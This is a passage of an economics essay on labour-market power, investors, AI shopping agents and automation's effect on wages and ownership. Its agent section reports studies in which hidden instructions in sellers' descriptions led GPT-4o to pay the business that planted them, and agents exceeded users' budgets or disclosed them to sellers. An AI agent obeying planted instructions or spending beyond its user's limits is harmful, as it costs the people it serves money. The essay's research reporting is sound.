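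The FTC tried to ban almost all non-competes in May 2024. A Texas court blocked the rule in August, two weeks before it was due to take effect. The commission dropped its appeals in September 2025. It removed the rule in February 2026, according to the FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The commission can still bring cases against individual companies, as it did with Rollins.

That leaves the matter mostly to the states. Barnes & Thornburg's *The State of Employment Law* lists outright bans on non-competes in California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma, and says Florida "openly embraces" them. Washington's ban takes effect on 30 June 2027. Sam Peak (2026), who favours full bans, counts at least ten states that restricted non-competes in 2026, including Tennessee, which banned them for employees earning less than $70,000. Bloomberg Government's *Punching In* (2026) reports that Virginia's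 new law protects workers laid off without severance pay.

Peak thinks such limits miss most of the economic benefit, because well-paid employees who can leave often start new firms. But low-paid workers are probably the least able to negotiate over a clause or hire a lawyer to fight it. McGreevy (2026) reported in October, in *GOP firebrand Luna joins California Democrat Khanna in surprising push to overhaul*, that a bill in Congress would ban non-competes for people who earn less than $100,000.

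Britain may also restrict non-compete clauses. Its competition authority, the CMA, supports banning them below a salary threshold and limiting their length above it. James (2026) reported in *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law* that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had promised a law in October 2026, but Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities* found few details later that month.

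### The defence of labour markets

Defenders of markets point out that workers do leave. About 2% of American employees quit in a typical month, mostly for other jobs, and losing even a small share of staff can hurt an employer. In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew studied the labour shortage that followed the pandemic. Young workers without a college education changed jobs more often, and pay at the bottom rose so fast that it reversed roughly a third of the growth in American wage inequality since 1980. Competition for workers can evidently raise pay a great deal, but the same episode suggests that this competition had been weaker before, since these workers had not suddenly become more skilled.

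Pay is also only part of what employers offer. Adam Smith noticed that disagreeable work tends to pay more, and that the public executioner earned more for the amount of work he did than people in any common trade. Firms can therefore save on wages by improving conditions. Suppose a factory job carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year, and workers want an extra £500 a year to accept it. A company with 10,000 such workers pays an extra £5 million a year in wages. If safety guards would remove the risk for £3 million, installing them saves the company £2 million, so even managers who care only about money have a reason to do it.

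Workers' demands for higher pay in dangerous jobs push firms to make those jobs safer only if workers know about the risk. A builder can see that a roof is high, but for much of the twentieth century, people who worked with asbestos had no way to see the danger, and the diseases often took decades to appear. When workers don't know about a risk, the company saves nothing on wages by reducing it.

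Working hours are much easier to judge. In *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (2017), Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais offered applicants to an American call centre a choice between jobs with different pay and hours. Most applicants wouldn't accept lower pay to set their own schedule, but on average applicants would give up 8% of their wages to work from home and 20% to avoid an employer who could change their hours at a week's notice.

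These were real applicants, so the results are better evidence than a survey about imaginary jobs. They suggest that many firms are right to offer ordinary fixed hours, but they don't explain why some shops and restaurants change people's shifts at short notice. If predictable shifts would cost such a firm less than 20% of its wage bill, it could offer them with slightly lower pay, and both sides would gain. Perhaps predictable shifts cost more than that, or perhaps staff would be slow to leave either way, so the firm has little reason to find out.

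### What minimum wages add

Minimum wages offer another test of monopsony power, because they should affect jobs differently when employers have it. In a perfectly competitive market, a minimum above the going wage makes firms employ fewer people. But suppose the law makes the bakery chain pay at least £14 an hour instead of £12.80. Another worker used to cost it £16, because it had to raise everyone's pay to attract her. Now everyone already gets £14, so she costs only £14, and the chain has a reason to hire more. It would employ fewer people than before only if the minimum went above £16.

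In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states and found no sign that New Jersey's restaurants had cut jobs. David Neumark and William Wascher used payroll records to dispute this. A much larger 2019 study by Doruk Cengiz and colleagues supports Card and Krueger. It found that after 138 state increases between 1979 and 2016, about as many jobs appeared at or just above the new minimum as disappeared below it.

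Besides monopsony, another possible reason is that employers raise prices instead of cutting staff. Péter Harasztosi and Attila Lindner estimated that consumers paid about 75% of the cost of a large minimum-wage increase in Hungary through higher prices. A study of American shop workers by José Azar and colleagues is better evidence for monopsony. A higher minimum wage reduced employment where many employers competed, but where a few employers dominated, it reduced employment less or even increased it. The results also suggest that one national minimum can be too low for some places and too high for others.

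### When investors sell

Investors can leave a firm much more easily than workers can, since selling shares takes seconds. Their leaving affects the firm's decisions if enough of them go to raise the return it has to offer. Suppose investors want a return of 8% a year. A company will then build a £100 million factory if it expects to earn at least £8 million a year from it. If enough investors shun the company, its share price falls and it has to offer the remaining investors a higher return. If that return is 10%, the company won't build the factory if it expects to earn only £9 million a year from it.

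Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen argued in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021) that the required return hardly moves. Every share that one investor sells, another buys, and the buyer wants compensation only for holding a slightly less balanced portfolio. A simple version of the calculation is:

extra return = a × s / (1 − s) × m × v

Here s is the share of investors' money that avoids the companies, m is the companies' share of the stock market, v is the risk in their shares that doesn't follow the rest of the market, measured as a variance, and a is how strongly investors dislike risk. Suppose a fifth of investors' money avoids companies that make up 5% of the market. With typical values of a (3) and v (0.0225), the extra return is 0.08 percentage points, so the factory has to earn £8.08 million instead of £8 million. If four fifths avoided them, the extra return would be 1.35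 percentage points, which might well stop some factories.

Some evidence points to a larger effect. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in *The Price of Sin* (2009) that shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies returned about three percentage points a year more than comparable shares, as would be expected if respectable investors avoid them. Other researchers attribute the difference to these companies' unusual profitability. A cigarette maker with plenty of cash may also not need new investors, because it can pay for its own factories.

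Investors who shun heavy polluters can even increase pollution. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue argue in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that these companies pollute more when their financing costs rise, because cleaner equipment takes years to pay for itself. Cheaper financing changes clean companies much less, because they have little pollution left to cut.

### Shareholders who want more than money

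An investor who keeps her shares can vote. Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should simply make money within the rules of society, since shareholders can spend their dividends on any other aims they have. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that this argument fails when it is cheaper for a company to avoid harm than for anyone else to repair it. Their example was Walmart's sale of high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders who worry about mass shootings may achieve more if Walmart stops selling the magazines than if they give the profits to a gun control campaign.

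Suppose a company saves £1 million by polluting a river, and the pollution does £3 million of damage to other people. A shareholder who owns 1% would lose £10,000 if the company stopped. Everyone else, including the other shareholders, would gain a net £2.01 million. If she cares about a stranger's pound only a hundredth as much as her own, that gain is worth £20,100 to her, so she votes to stop. If she sold her shares instead, somebody else would own them and the company would go on polluting.

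This is a good argument for voting rather than selling, but it depends on shareholders voting. Most small investors own shares through funds, whose managers vote on their behalf. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on the oil company's board because much larger funds supported it. That support soon faded. BlackRock, the largest fund manager, backed 47% of environmental and social proposals in 2021 and about 4% in 2024. Votes are also counted per share, and the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine tenths of the shares that households hold. A shareholder vote may not help the people by the river if these households have different concerns.

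### When rivals have the same owners

Large funds own shares in most big companies, including ones that are supposed to compete with each other. In the earlier example of two bakeries that each earn £100 a day, a baker who undercut his rival earned £190 and left the rival with nothing. Investors who owned shares only in his bakery would welcome this. But someone who owned half of each bakery would see her share of the day's profits fall from £100 to £95, so she would prefer both bakeries to keep their prices high.

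In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that American air fares were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been if the airlines had separate owners. Investors may buy shares in airlines that are about to become more profitable, so the researchers also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another large fund manager, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to any particular route. Fares rose more on the routes where the purchase increased common ownership most.

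Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the airline data in 2022. They argued that the measure of common ownership combines who owns the airlines with each airline's share of passengers on a route, and that the passenger shares produced the result. The findings also depended on how researchers treated airlines in bankruptcy, when shareholders have little control. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson studied breakfast cereals and found that prices were more consistent with companies maximising their own profits than with companies looking after their shareholders' other investments.

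It is also unclear how a fund manager with stakes in thousands of companies would get an airline to raise the fare on one route. Miguel Antón and colleagues suggest that the manager would not need to request it. They found that where rivals have more owners in common, executives' pay depends less on their own company's performance, which gives them less reason to compete for customers. This makes the theory more plausible, but the evidence that common owners raise prices is still weak.

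In November 2024, eleven states led by Texas sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their stakes in coal companies to push for lower output and had thereby raised electricity prices. The fund managers denied it. An environmentalist might want shareholders to push for lower coal output, but if competing companies cut output together, their customers pay more whatever the motive.

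### Whom investors protect

Investors are good at stopping managers from wasting money. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied American states that made hostile takeovers harder, which left managers with less to fear from their shareholders. They reported that managers then closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and that productivity fell while workers' pay rose, particularly for white-collar staff. So investors' pressure had been making firms more efficient, partly at the expense of their employees.

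Whether customers gain from investors' pressure on firms depends on what makes money. Private equity firms buy whole companies and press them hard for returns, so their purchases are a useful test. Shai Bernstein and Albert Sheen found that restaurant chains in Florida committed fewer hygiene violations after private equity firms bought them, most clearly in the branches the chains ran themselves. Atul Gupta and colleagues studied American nursing homes, where the government pays for much of the care and frail patients can rarely judge it or move. Homes that private equity firms bought went on to employ fewer front-line nurses, and their short-stay patients became about a tenth more likely to die during their stay or in the three months after it.

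## Whether AI agents buy what their users would want

An AI agent could in principle compare nursing homes for a patient too frail to do it herself. But *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that by late 2026 only 23% of adults trusted AI to handle a transaction, although 54% had used it for at least one shopping task. AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, though in the United States traffic from them had grown almost fivefold in a year.

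The caution seems reasonable. That autumn Visa told 22 AI agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and each agent made 15 shopping trips. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misinterpreted what the shopper wanted or failed to ask about important details, such as whether the television had to work with video games.

### Shops that keep agents out

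According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), Amazon blocks outside shopping agents and builds its own, while the shopping channel QVC lets them complete purchases. Walmart sells through Google's Gemini assistant, but once a shopper picks an item, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket. Walmart has a reason to do this, since Wahba reports that Sparky's users spend 35% more per order than the average Walmart customer, though they may have been bigger spenders to begin with.

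When sellers block AI agents, the agents are less likely to make it easy for shoppers to switch. Suppose a shopper always buys from Amazon, where a kettle costs £30, and another shop sells it for £26. An agent that can visit both will tell her, and Amazon then has to cut its price or lose the sale. If Amazon keeps the agent out, she has to look up Amazon's price herself, which the agent was supposed to do for her. She could also end up paying more. If Amazon's price is £22 and she doesn't check, the agent will still buy the kettle from the other shop for £26.

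A shop that blocks AI agents loses the customers who shop only through them. Few small shops can afford to lose those sales, but a shop that people visit out of habit can. PYMNTS found that about 60% of people's most recent AI-assisted purchases still ended on Amazon's website. So blocking agents is most practical for the big sellers that customers most need help leaving.

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature, an agent that buys products from other shops' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. Amazon can then record what its customers buy from competitors.

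Amazon also sued Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops on Amazon for its users. A March 2026 ruling temporarily barred the agent, but an appeals court overturned it in August, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* explains that the court thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that the agent had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws, because the court considered the user, not Perplexity, to be accessing the site. The judges also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reported.

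The court left its ruling in place in September, but it decided only whether to keep a temporary ban. The decision doesn't require shops to design their sites so that agents can use them. In October, PYMNTS still listed Amazon among the retailers that block agents.

### What agents pick from a page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to see what AI agents choose. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They showed each model a page with eight products in two rows of four and asked it to buy one that would suit a typical person. Each model made about 4,000 choices across eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. The researchers shuffled the products at random and varied their prices, ratings and badges to measure how each affected the models' choices.

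Their statistical model gives every feature a weight, b, which changes a product's chance of being chosen:

new chance = p × e^b / (1 − p + p × e^b)

Here p is the chance without the feature, and e is about 2.718. For Gemini, the shop's "Overall Pick" badge had a weight b of 1.9, so e^b is about 6.7 and the badge raises a product's chance from 10% to 43%. The table applies the formula to other changes.

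| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Price 10% lower | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Top row instead of bottom | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |

A seller that moved up a row could roughly double its price and still sell as much to Claude or GPT-4.1. The models also differed in which columns they favoured: GPT-4.1 favoured the one on the left, Claude the two in the middle, and Gemini the two on the right. Favouring the top row can make sense on a real site, where it may hold better products, but the positions here were random. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

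The penalty for a "sponsored" tag helps buyers only a little, because it is small and a seller that pays for an advertisement usually gets a better position too. With Claude as the shopping agent, a product that paid to move from the bottom row to the top would go from being chosen 10% of the time to about 25%, even after the penalty.

The agents were also not unusually sensitive to price. Their demand had an elasticity of between 1.6 and 2.2, about the same as estimates for human shoppers choosing between brands. By Lerner's formula, agents like these would not narrow sellers' margins. They became much more sensitive to price when the researchers told them to prioritize it, so it can help for users who care about price to say so.

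If many people delegate to the same model, its tendencies can determine which firms survive. Claude chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands never sold. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the row the model chose from most often changed from the bottom to the top, and sales moved between products. A manufacturer could therefore suddenly lose its customers after a model update, even if no one's preferences had changed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that buyers direct production.

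Sellers can adapt to these buyers. The researchers had another AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents, without inventing any features. This made no clear difference in three quarters of the cases, but in the rest it could help a lot. A new description raised one mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 22 percentage points. Average gains ranged from about 3 to 6 points, depending on the model. A clearer description may help an agent choose well, but the mousepad itself was no better. Only one seller at a time rewrote its description, so the gains might partly cancel out if all sellers did.

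Product order and labels also influence people, so the agents should be compared with human shoppers. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 17 models and 30 people the same choices between pairs of products. Adding a line such as "This product is a best seller!" changed people's chance of choosing a product by about 10 percentage points, and changing the order of the products changed it by 4. The agents' responses to order, ratings, price and promotional lines were often three to ten times as large as people's, and some exceeded 90 points. Some large responses are reasonable, since an agent that always takes the cheaper of two similar products is doing its job, but a large response to the order of two browser tabs is harder to defend.

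### When the seller has an agent too

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, put agents on both sides of a simulated market. Agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. Each customer wanted particular dishes and amenities, and the researchers scored every purchase like this:

customer's gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the customer gets everything she asked for and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the dishes. If they cost £15 on average, the value is £30, so a customer whose agent finds everything for £13 gains £17. If the agent pays £11 at a restaurant without the live music she asked for, fit is 0 and she loses the £11.

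When the researchers handed each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better. Most of these agents contacted only a few businesses however many they had found, even though the main attraction of an agent is that it can look at far more offers than a person would.

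The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. First offers won between 60% and 100% of the time and third offers hardly ever won, which typically gave the fastest business an advantage of 10 to 30 times. This does no harm if the later offers are no better, but an agent that pays before seeing them can't know whether they are. If restaurants learn that speed wins, they will spend money on faster software instead of better food.

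In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded employees' actual belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees each told an agent what they wanted to sell and buy, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then haggled in an office chat channel without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

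Every agent in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. The company also ran three other markets without carrying out the deals. In two of these, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Across all four markets, Opus agents sold the same item for an estimated $2.68 more than Haiku agents did and bought it for $2.45 less. So somebody who sold one item and bought another through Haiku ended up about $5 worse off, when the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

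The people with the weaker agent didn't notice, and on average they rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku, which could easily be chance. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading cheap things, so they may not have looked very hard. But if users can't tell that their agent bargains badly, which would make its bargaining a credence good like car repair, they have no reason to replace it, and its maker has little reason to improve it.

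The benefit of better bargaining also depends partly on the other side having a weaker agent. An Opus seller gained almost exactly what an Opus buyer saved, so if everybody upgraded to Opus, the two advantages would roughly cancel. Besides getting better prices, Opus users completed about two more deals each.

### Overspending and giving the game away

Small differences in bargaining matter more when goods are expensive. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate over electronics, vehicles and property. Weak buyers paid a strong seller up to about 2% more than a strong buyer did, which would be 40p on a £20 toaster but £6,000 on a £300,000 house. Weak sellers lost more, earning about 9.5% less on average.

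Some agents also went over budget. Each buyer's agent had instructions to reject any price above its user's budget, but Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded the limit about 12% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 2% of the time. When budgets were generous, several models sometimes paid more than the list price, often because the seller had asked what the budget was and the agent had disclosed it. Agents with larger budgets also haggled less, so a user who sets a high limit just to be safe may end up paying more.

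An AI agent can reveal how much its user would pay without mentioning a number. In an experiment in *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), an agent shopped for headphones using only a description of its user, such as a consultant who takes long flights. A second AI model read the agent's conversation with the seller and guessed the most the user would pay. Each description represented a spending limit between $50 and $500, and the guesses rose almost dollar for dollar with that limit. Deleting every mention of the user's job, lifestyle and possessions hardly changed the result, because the agent's questions about features and prices were enough to infer the limit. When the agent instead had a secret dollar limit and no description, the guesses rose by only 21 cents for each extra dollar.

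The researchers wrote each description to suggest a certain level of spending, so ordinary users may reveal less. But an agent that does its job well still reveals something about its user, because a student's agent finds suitable headphones by asking the questions a student would ask. A seller that can read those questions can charge each customer close to the most she would pay, unless a rival undercuts it.

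Buyers' agents may also misjudge sellers. Erlei and Meub had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play both the customers and the experts in the laboratory market for treatments. When customers can see which treatment they get, prices of 3 for the small one and 7 for the big one keep an expert honest. If a rival charges 3 and 6, he profits only from the small treatment, because the big one costs him 6 to provide. He therefore gives everybody the small one, which cures only about half of them. As a customer, GPT-5.1 responded to how low the prices were rather than to the incentives they gave the expert.

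When agents met only once, most of these markets broke down unless the rules required experts to solve the problem. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and customers came back, but the experts kept cheating. Letting customers recognise an expert who had cheated them had no consistent effect. The agents traded more and at lower prices than people in the same kind of experiment, but a few sellers took much more of the business.

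Cheating almost disappeared when the researchers told the experts' model to care about fairness or about everyone's total gain. This suggests that AI sellers could be made honest, but a business that profits from overcharging has little reason to give its agent that instruction.

### Which flaws a better model would fix

All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Simple mistakes were already becoming rarer. When one product in the mock shop was 1% cheaper than otherwise identical products, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed it more than 63% of the time, while GPT-4.1 missed a slightly cheaper product about 9% of the time. The latest models that Allouah and colleagues tested almost never ignored an instruction about budget, colour or brand.

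Stronger models were also harder to manipulate. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses put fake awards in their descriptions, or hidden instructions telling agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted virtually all of these attempts, while the hidden instructions often led GPT-4o to send every payment to the business that used them.

The preference for first offers may be more persistent, because every model had it. Even Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to fool, took the first offer every time in some tests. But a marketplace could solve this without a better model by holding offers until it can show them all at once.

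A better model doesn't help users if its maker profits from steering them. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) argues that a more capable model only pursues its objective more effectively, and predicts that a platform's agent will therefore get better at keeping customers on the platform. The prediction fits the experiments in which chatbots promoted sponsored books and flights when told to.

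Companies don't have to build their agents that way. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) defends general assistants that show alternatives and admit when nothing fits, even though this makes them poor salespeople. It suggests that merchants who want a salesperson should build a separate agent and be open about its purpose.

An agent that tries to serve its user can still pick up advertisements from the tools it uses. Many agents connect to outside services through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. In November 2026, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues checked 101,363 openly accessible servers that use it and found evidence of advertising on only 0.57% (*Ads for Agents*, 2026). But just 9.3% of the advertisements carried a clear "sponsored" label, and about two thirds of the links hid where they led. An agent can't give sponsored products less weight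 if nobody has labelled them. Even when there is a label, the user sees it only if the agent's model passes it on.

Advertising of this kind is still rare, although the researchers couldn't check servers that require a login. The companies running the servers inserted at least half of the advertisements themselves, so rules for advertising networks would miss many of them. The researchers propose building an advertising label into the protocol, so that the user's app could display it whatever the model wrote.

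### A legal duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to treat companies that build or run agents as fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests ahead of their own. They think this matters most where mistakes can do serious harm, as in finance and health care.

They don't think disclosure is enough. Suppose two pairs of headphones suit a user equally well, one at £50 and one at £60, and the agent's maker earns an £8 commission on the £60 pair. A notice could tell her about the commission, but if the agent never shows her the £50 pair, she can't tell what the commission has cost her. Under a duty of loyalty, the agent would have to recommend the £50 pair.

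Existing law doesn't clearly require that. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has mostly pursued companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. The European Union's AI Act focuses on predefined categories of risk, which are unlikely to cover an agent that buys overpriced headphones. In June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would require providers of AI agents to register with the FTC and would ban agents from benefiting their providers at users' expense. It was still a discussion draft in August.

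Companies may object that loyalty is too hard to specify for systems that even their makers don't fully understand. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* replies that this would be a reason not to release the agents rather than to leave them unregulated. That reply is too quick, since nobody can fully explain a human adviser's choices either. A better answer is that regulators can test for disloyalty without understanding the model. They could run the same purchase many times, changing only which product pays a commission, and see whether the agent's choice changes.

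*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) proposes using agency law as a guide to which harms to prevent, rather than applying it directly, because the law developed for human agents and AI agents are software. That difference is less of a problem for Genasci Smith and colleagues, because they would impose the duty on companies, not the software.

A duty of loyalty would also fail to prevent many of the losses in these experiments. Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses in their market to agents' mistakes, not to conflicts of interest, and Haiku was as loyal to its users as Opus was. The law could require competence too, but it would then have to specify how well an agent must bargain. A strict duty might also eliminate agents that are free to use because commissions fund them, and people who couldn't afford to pay for an agent might be left with a weaker one or none.

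It is also unclear what loyalty means when a user wants something that is bad for her. A smoker may tell her agent that she wants to quit, then tell it the next day to order cigarettes. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require agents to serve their users' best interests, but only within the task the user has delegated. Under that rule, the agent could probably buy the cigarettes, but it couldn't choose the brand that paid the agent's maker the most.

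## Whether production follows human wants if wages fall

Firms serve people who can pay, whether or not those people work. They compete hard to sell cruises and hearing aids to retired people who will never work again, while drug companies have long neglected diseases that mainly affect poor people, however hard those people work. Kulveit and colleagues worry that markets will stop serving people once firms no longer need their work, which is too strong if taken literally. But most people get their money by working, and even a perfectly loyal agent can't buy much for someone with no money. Whether firms keep serving people therefore depends a lot on whether people could still pay if their wages fell.

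### Who earns and who owns

American workers' share of nonfarm business output has reached a record low, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. On a measure that covers the whole economy, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of income in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) forecasts that 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers get less than half. Workers aren't necessarily earning less, because their share can also fall when profits grow faster than pay.

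AI has probably caused little of the fall so far, since most of it happened before firms used AI much. In his 2026 speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr saw little evidence that AI had displaced workers across the economy.

The fall in labour's share of income hasn't reduced consumer spending as a share of output. Kulveit and colleagues put American consumer spending at about 70% of output and describe it as fairly stable. Investment income, government payments and borrowing have evidently made up the difference.

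Investments can replace wages only for people who own them, and ownership is very unequal. Barr says that the poorer half of American households hold less than 3% of the country's wealth, while the richest 0.1% hold 15%. Company shares are even more concentrated. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports that in 2023 the richest 1% of households owned 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorer half owned 1%. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and better robots are unlikely to raise the return on an ordinary house near Kansas City.

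### More to spend, but a smaller share

Suppose an economy's output is 100. Workers earn 60 and spend it all. Owners earn 40, spend 10 and invest 30, so people consume 70% of output. Automation then raises output to 1,000, but wages rise only to 100, which workers still spend in full. Owners earn 900, spend 180 and invest 720. People now consume 280, four times as much as before, but only 28% of output.

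The result depends heavily on how much owners spend and on who the owners are:

| | Wages | Owners' income | People consume | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 40 | 70 | 70% |
| Owners spend a fifth | 100 | 900 | 280 | 28% |
| Owners spend two thirds | 100 | 900 | 700 | 70% |
| Workers own a third of the capital and spend all it earns, other owners spend a fifth | 100 | 900 | 520 | 52% |
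| Owners spend a twentieth | 100 | 900 | 145 | 14.5% |
| No wages, owners spend a twentieth | 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

People as a whole consume less than before only in the last row, but the total doesn't show how consumption is divided among them. Suppose the poorer half of the population earns a quarter of all wages and owns 1% of the capital. Before automation, their income is 15.4. After automation, it is 34 if total wages are 100. If wages disappear, it is 10, a third less than before automation, although the economy produces ten times as much.

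A fall in the share of output that people consume can also look worse than it is. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complains that the separate assumptions in Trammell's argument are easy to lose track of. One of them is how fast equipment wears out. Trammell cites an estimate that the chips used for AI lose 30% of their value a year. If owners' machines are worth 2,000 and wear out that fast, 600 of the 720 that owners invest only replaces old machines. People consume 280 of the 400 in output that remains, or 70%. Most of the economy still goes to making machines, but the owners have much less to spend than their income of 900 suggests.

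### Why wages might fall

In 2018 the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz wrote about "worker-replacing technological change", in which machines compete with people in nearly everything people do. Wages could rise for a long time before machines reached that point.

Suppose baking a loaf takes ten equal tasks, and a baker working by hand makes 10 loaves an hour. If cheap machines take over five of the tasks, he can make 20 loaves an hour. If they take over nine, he can make 100, and his time is worth far more, as long as people want that much bread. When they take over the tenth, a bakery can do without him, and it won't pay him more than the machine costs. So decades of rising wages would not show that wages will keep rising.

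Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulated such a transition in 2024. In one version, which Kulveit and colleagues reproduce in simplified form, wages grow at first and then collapse before machines can do every task. This can happen because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, which lowers pay unless firms build enough machines to expand output quickly. Korinek and Suh also found that wages could rise forever if there were always enough harder tasks that only people could do.

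Trammell asks what would happen to inequality. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that capital tends to become ever more concentrated, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell thinks this process limited itself in the past. Extra hammers are of little use without extra workers to swing them, so as owners accumulated capital, the return on it fell and wages rose. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports this account for the United States, where it found that capital does not easily replace labour.

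Robots that need no human workers would end that protection. Owners could keep adding robots without making them much less useful, and the share of income going to capital would approach 100%. Trammell therefore concludes that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. Historical evidence can't settle this because it comes from economies in which machines always needed workers.

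Poor countries could lose their best way of catching up. They have grown quickly by giving workers better equipment, but Korinek and Stiglitz pointed out in 2021 that plentiful workers are no advantage if machines can replace them.

### Can investment serve nobody?

An optimist can reply that machines don't want anything. Somebody owns the 720 that goes into new machines, and presumably she invests it to spend more later. If so, production still follows human wants, though they are the owners' wants and may be met only after a long delay.

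The delay could be very long. Suppose two people each own machines worth £1 million that earn 20% a year, however many machines there are. One spends half of her income, so her wealth grows by 10% a year. The other spends a tenth, so his grows by 18%. After 50 years she has £117 million and he has £3.9 billion, or 97% of the total. Their combined spending has fallen from 30% of their income to 11%, though neither has changed their habits. Trammell expects wealth to pass in this way to whoever reinvests most.

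A family trust can bar heirs from drawing down its wealth quickly, even if they want to. American charitable foundations must generally spend 5% of their assets a year, but a foundation that earns 20% could follow that rule and still grow by about 15% a year. Capital can therefore keep accumulating under the instructions of someone who died long ago.

Firms can trade with one another without selling anything to households. A chip maker buys electricity, the power company buys robots and the robot maker buys chips. If each reinvests its profits, all three can grow as long as they have land and materials. Their shareholders could stop this by demanding dividends, so the argument that production will ultimately serve human wants holds only while shareholders control the firms.

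The economist Tyler Cowen expects that many people will own AI and that rival systems will keep one another in check. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi answers that even if every AI obeyed its user, owners would have to give up control, because those who insisted on approving each decision would lose business. Shareholders already leave most decisions to managers and still collect dividends. But they can fire managers and hire others, which would be harder to do if nobody understood the business well enough to judge the replacements.

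Commenting on Trammell's essay, Kulveit went further and predicted that AIs would end up owning nearly all capital because they would know better than people which new kinds were worth having. The law doesn't currently let software own property. thezvi expects that many people would agree to act as a front for an AI, but governments that want to prevent this have time to prepare. Passive owners who never spend seem a more likely problem than AIs that own capital.

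### Replacing wages with ownership or transfers

People who own enough machines don't need wages. In the table, giving workers a third of the capital raises consumption from 280 to 520. A government could get the same result by taxing a third of owners' income and giving it to people who spend it, if the owners still spend a fifth of what they have left.

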